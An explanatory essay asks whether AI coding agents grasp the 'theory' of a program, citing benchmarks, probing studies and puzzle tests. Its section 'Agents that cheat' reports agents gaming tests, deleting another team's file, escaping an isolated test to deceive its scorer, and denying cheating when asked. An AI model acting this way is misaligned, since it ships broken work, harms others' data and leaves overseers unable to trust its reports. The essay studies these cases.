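Tests may not reveal this kind of damage. Suppose a shop's program adds sales tax in a single function, and the government exempts books. A programmer who knows the design changes that function. Another programmer adds separate exceptions to the till, the website and the refund page. Both versions charge the right amounts, but if the government later exempts newspapers, whoever updates the second version has to change it in three places and may forget one.

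Naur took his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well, explain it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how the code relates to the world, justify each part of it and modify it sensibly. Someone who can explain a program can also predict what it will do. For example, anyone who knows how the code handles refunds can say what it will do with an unusual one. A code generator that had the theory of a program should therefore be able to explain it, change it in keeping with its design and predict what it will do with new inputs.

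Naur thought that a program's theory was "inextricably bound to human beings", but his argument doesn't show that only people can have one. He argued that to modify a program well, someone has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that rules can't capture such resemblances, any more than they can capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. But neural networks can recognise faces and tunes. Either the numbers in a network count as rules, in which case rules can capture these resemblances, or a machine can recognise them without rules.

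He also called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, but then described the attempt as costly and likely to produce a different theory from the original. Coding agents often have to attempt it, because they start with a project's files and have no colleague who remembers why the code was written that way.

### Predicting what a program will do

Predicting a program's output means following what happens to its data. Suppose a program starts with a total of 0 and goes through the numbers 3, 8 and 5. If a number is larger than the total, the program adds it; otherwise it subtracts 1 from the total. The total becomes 3, then 11, then 10. Someone who guessed that the program was adding up the list would answer 16.

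In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues published CRUXEval, a test of this ability with 800 short Python functions. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing, it predicted the correct output for 81 per cent of them and found an input that would produce a given output for 75 per cent. A language model had generated the functions for the test, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised many answers. Researchers at Meta later trained a model on records of how variables change, line by line, as programs run. Ordinary code files seldom include these intermediate steps.

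In 2023, Antonio Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested language models on Python programs that swap the names of two built-in functions, so that "len", which normally measures length, prints text, and "print" measures length. The models kept using the names in their ordinary senses, and some of the larger models were more confident in the wrong code than smaller ones. The swap would confuse a human programmer too, but a careful one would notice the line that made it. These models had to choose the next piece of code immediately, whereas a current agent can reason first and then run what it has written.

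### Whether a network keeps track of a running program

A model that writes down every step of a program can use those steps to work out the output. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, computer scientists at MIT, investigated whether a network also keeps track of a program internally. They trained a small language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid with instructions such as "move" and "turn left". Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never showed the grid in between.

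As the network wrote a program, a probe could determine from the network's internal numbers where the robot would be at that point in the program and which way it would face. The probe became more accurate during training, and by the end of training the network wrote correct programs for 92.4 per cent of the test tasks.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the network stored only the instructions, leaving the probe to work out the robot's position from them. They gave the instructions different meanings, so that "turn left", for example, might turn the robot right. They then calculated where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained a new probe to find those positions from the same internal numbers. If the first probe had been working out the positions itself, the second should have learned to do so about as well. It did worse, which suggests that the network itself represented the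 effects of the instructions.

The robot's language is tiny compared with Python, and the experiment doesn't prove that the network used this information to choose its next instruction. But it is evidence against the idea that training on text can teach a network only which words usually go together.

In 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas, also at MIT, studied how networks keep track of changes. Their models had to work out the order of objects after a series of rearrangements. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, and then repeats both swaps. Going step by step, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The first two swaps together move the first cup to the end, and doing that twice also gives CAB.

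Some of the networks combined neighbouring rearrangements in roughly this way, layer by layer, instead of following them one at a time. Others first ruled out some of the answers by using whether the number of swaps was odd or even. A person who used either shortcut would still be working out where the cups were. But the second kind of network was less reliable on long sequences, so two networks that do equally well on short sequences may not do equally well on longer ones.

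### Explaining code and changing it

In 2024, Miltiadis Allamanis and colleagues proposed a way to check a model's explanations of code. The model describes a piece of code in ordinary language, then writes new code from the description alone, and the researchers test whether the two pieces of code do the same thing. A vague or wrong description will usually fail. But a description that merely restates each line can pass without explaining why the line is there, so the method tests Naur's first ability better than his second.

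Models are less dependable when they explain themselves. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model's account of why it wrote a line of code may therefore not describe how it produced that line. Its explanation of what a payroll program does can still be right, because it can read the program but has no comparable access to its own network.

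The best evidence about modification comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition. According to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, the benchmark aims to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a change (accept it into the project). More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the grading combines tests the agent hasn't seen with a maintainer's list of criteria, which cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions. The second programmer's tax exemptions could pass the tests and still lose marks on the maintainer's criteria.

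The tasks became considerably larger in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The maintainers' own solutions altered 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines, on average, than those in version 1.1. Cognition gives these scores:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
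| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Each solution earns points for the criteria it meets, but it gets zero if it fails one that a maintainer would treat as a reason to refuse it. The score is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

On the earlier version, all six models scored within eight points of each other. On the larger tasks, the best two scored about ten points lower and the other four scored between 19 and 26 points lower. Testing the models on small changes had apparently hidden differences in how well they could work within somebody else's design.

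These results are hard to reconcile with Naur's claim that nobody can recover a program's theory from its text. At least some agents recover enough of the theory to make changes that the program's maintainers would accept. But their failures are the kind Naur would have predicted. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, reports that models have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing a change's long-term consequences. A skilled human newcomer would often have the same trouble, as the second compiler group did. The published scores don't include a human newcomer's score for comparison.

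An agent might also do well on an open-source project because the project was in its training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reduces this risk by testing agents on code that companies keep private, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, resolving 38.8 per cent. The exact figure means little because there were only ten tasks, but the agent could not have found the solutions on the public internet.

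### Agents that cheat

An agent that can see the test for a median function could pass it with a one-entry lookup table that returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, while getting every other list wrong. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, calls this reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. People and language models can both miss it when reviewing an agent's work, so Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses them.

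NIST, the US standards agency, describes another form, which it calls solution contamination. This happens when an agent solves a task using information it wasn't supposed to have and wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. A high score may then reflect what the agent looked up.

How often agents cheat varies enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The rates include:

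| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are rough estimates. According to Faisal, the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But that uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between the top and the bottom of the table. Grok 4.7, which cheated in about half of its runs here, came third in the FrontierCode 2.0 table. Anyone who judges a program by its performance therefore has to look at how it passed, at least when the score comes from an automatic check.

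Cheating doesn't always mean that an agent failed to understand the task. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It might not have worked out that the file mattered, or it might have done so and deleted the file anyway. Some cheating also takes considerable ingenuity. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test in July 2026 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive its scorer. They did not do the assigned task, but it is hard to describe what they did without saying that they were working something out.

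Other cheating looks more like imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which is a strange choice for an agent that has taken in the label and is trying to get its work accepted.

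Vaid gave agents a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at. Among those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't seen one. The old cheat wouldn't have fitted the new problem, so these agents must have carried over something more general than its text.

Asking the agent what it did doesn't help much. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A programmer who had a theory of the program, in Naur's sense, could explain how it worked. A model that gives a false account may lack that knowledge or may have it and not report it, and the answer alone won't show which.

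### Memorised answers and general methods

Changing the task is a more direct way to find out what a program has learned. In a well-known interview exercise, candidates write code that counts upwards but prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Many solutions check whether a number is divisible by 15, which is 3 times 5. Suppose the interviewer changes 3 and 5 to 4 and 6. A candidate who knows why 15 worked will check for 12, but one who has only memorised the form of the answer will multiply the two numbers and check for 24, so the code will go wrong at 12.

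If a program stays accurate when researchers change the numbers, names or rules in a question, memorisation is a poor explanation, because a memorised answer works only for the original question. A general method would also work for the variants. Block's imaginary machine could still store an answer to every variant, but no real program has enough storage to do that.

A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the variant may be more difficult, or the program may have a method that works for only some variants. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 programming problems in an imagined version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 did clearly worse than with ordinary Python but still solved many of the problems. It can't have been relying entirely on memorised answers or using a fully general method.

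People's methods are often tied to familiar cases too. Psychologists have shown people four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They asked which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose wrongly. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of the problem set in a bar, with cards showing what someone was drinking and how old they were. Nearly three-quarters correctly checked the beer drinker and the person under age, although almost none of them could solve the version with letters and numbers. We wouldn't conclude from that failure that the students weren't thinking when they solved the bar version.

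### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three versions that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

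The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related versions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

This fall looks like the mark of a model that has learned answers without a method, but occasional slips could produce much of it. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets four answers in a row right is:

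0.97<sup>4</sup> = 0.885

A person who made a careless mistake in three answers out of a hundred would show the same decline. The researchers also chose questions that exposed weaknesses, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Someone with poor eyesight may miscount the mugs without being worse at thinking.

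The result still matters to anyone who relies on these models. We can normally trust a person who can prove theorems to count mugs, but a model's success on a hard task is less of a guide to how it will do on an easy one.

People are not perfectly reliable on simple questions either. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions, that need only a high-school education. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent, which suggests, though the group is small, that people miss about one in six. SimpleBench used to state that people outperformed every model tested, but that claim has since been struck out.

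### The argument over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known use of variation tests against the claim that language models reason. They chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

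Models trained to reason in writing did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles but did better on medium ones. When the puzzles passed a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. One model could solve the five-disc tower but failed at an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. Its success seemed to depend on how familiar the puzzle was as well as how long.

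Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, naming Claude as his co-author. He pointed out that some of the larger river puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that writing out every move for a tall tower could exceed the limit on answer length. When he asked for a short program to print the moves, the models could write one.

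The first objection was right. The second explains only part of the result, since models began to fail on towers whose solutions would have fitted. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025, asking for the moves in stages, and models still had trouble at around eight discs. But when the river puzzles had solutions, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

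A collapse on long puzzles also doesn't prove that a model lacks the method. An eight-disc tower takes 255 moves. A player who makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, and never goes back to correct a mistake, will finish without an error only about 8 per cent of the time:

0.99<sup>255</sup> ≈ 0.08

At 99.9 per cent the figure is about 77 per cent, so a small improvement on each move can look like a sudden new ability.

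In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They had a small language model choose one move at a time and took several votes on each. People had supplied the strategy and divided the work, so the model didn't have to plan. But the experiment showed that the failures of June 2025 didn't mark a fixed limit on what language models could be used to do.

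A current coding agent can solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle more simply by writing a program. To move n discs, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, the largest disc to the target peg, and then the n − 1 back on top of it. Textbooks contain this program, so writing it is weak evidence that the agent worked anything out. If the agent could adapt the program to newly invented rules, memory would be a much less likely explanation.

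Halpern could accept even that and say that the agent was carrying out a more general method, not thinking. More variations wouldn't change his mind, because they can show only how general the method is. He would then have to explain what a person adds to the method when solving the same puzzle. Searle would answer that the person understands what the discs are, and that no test of the moves could measure this understanding.
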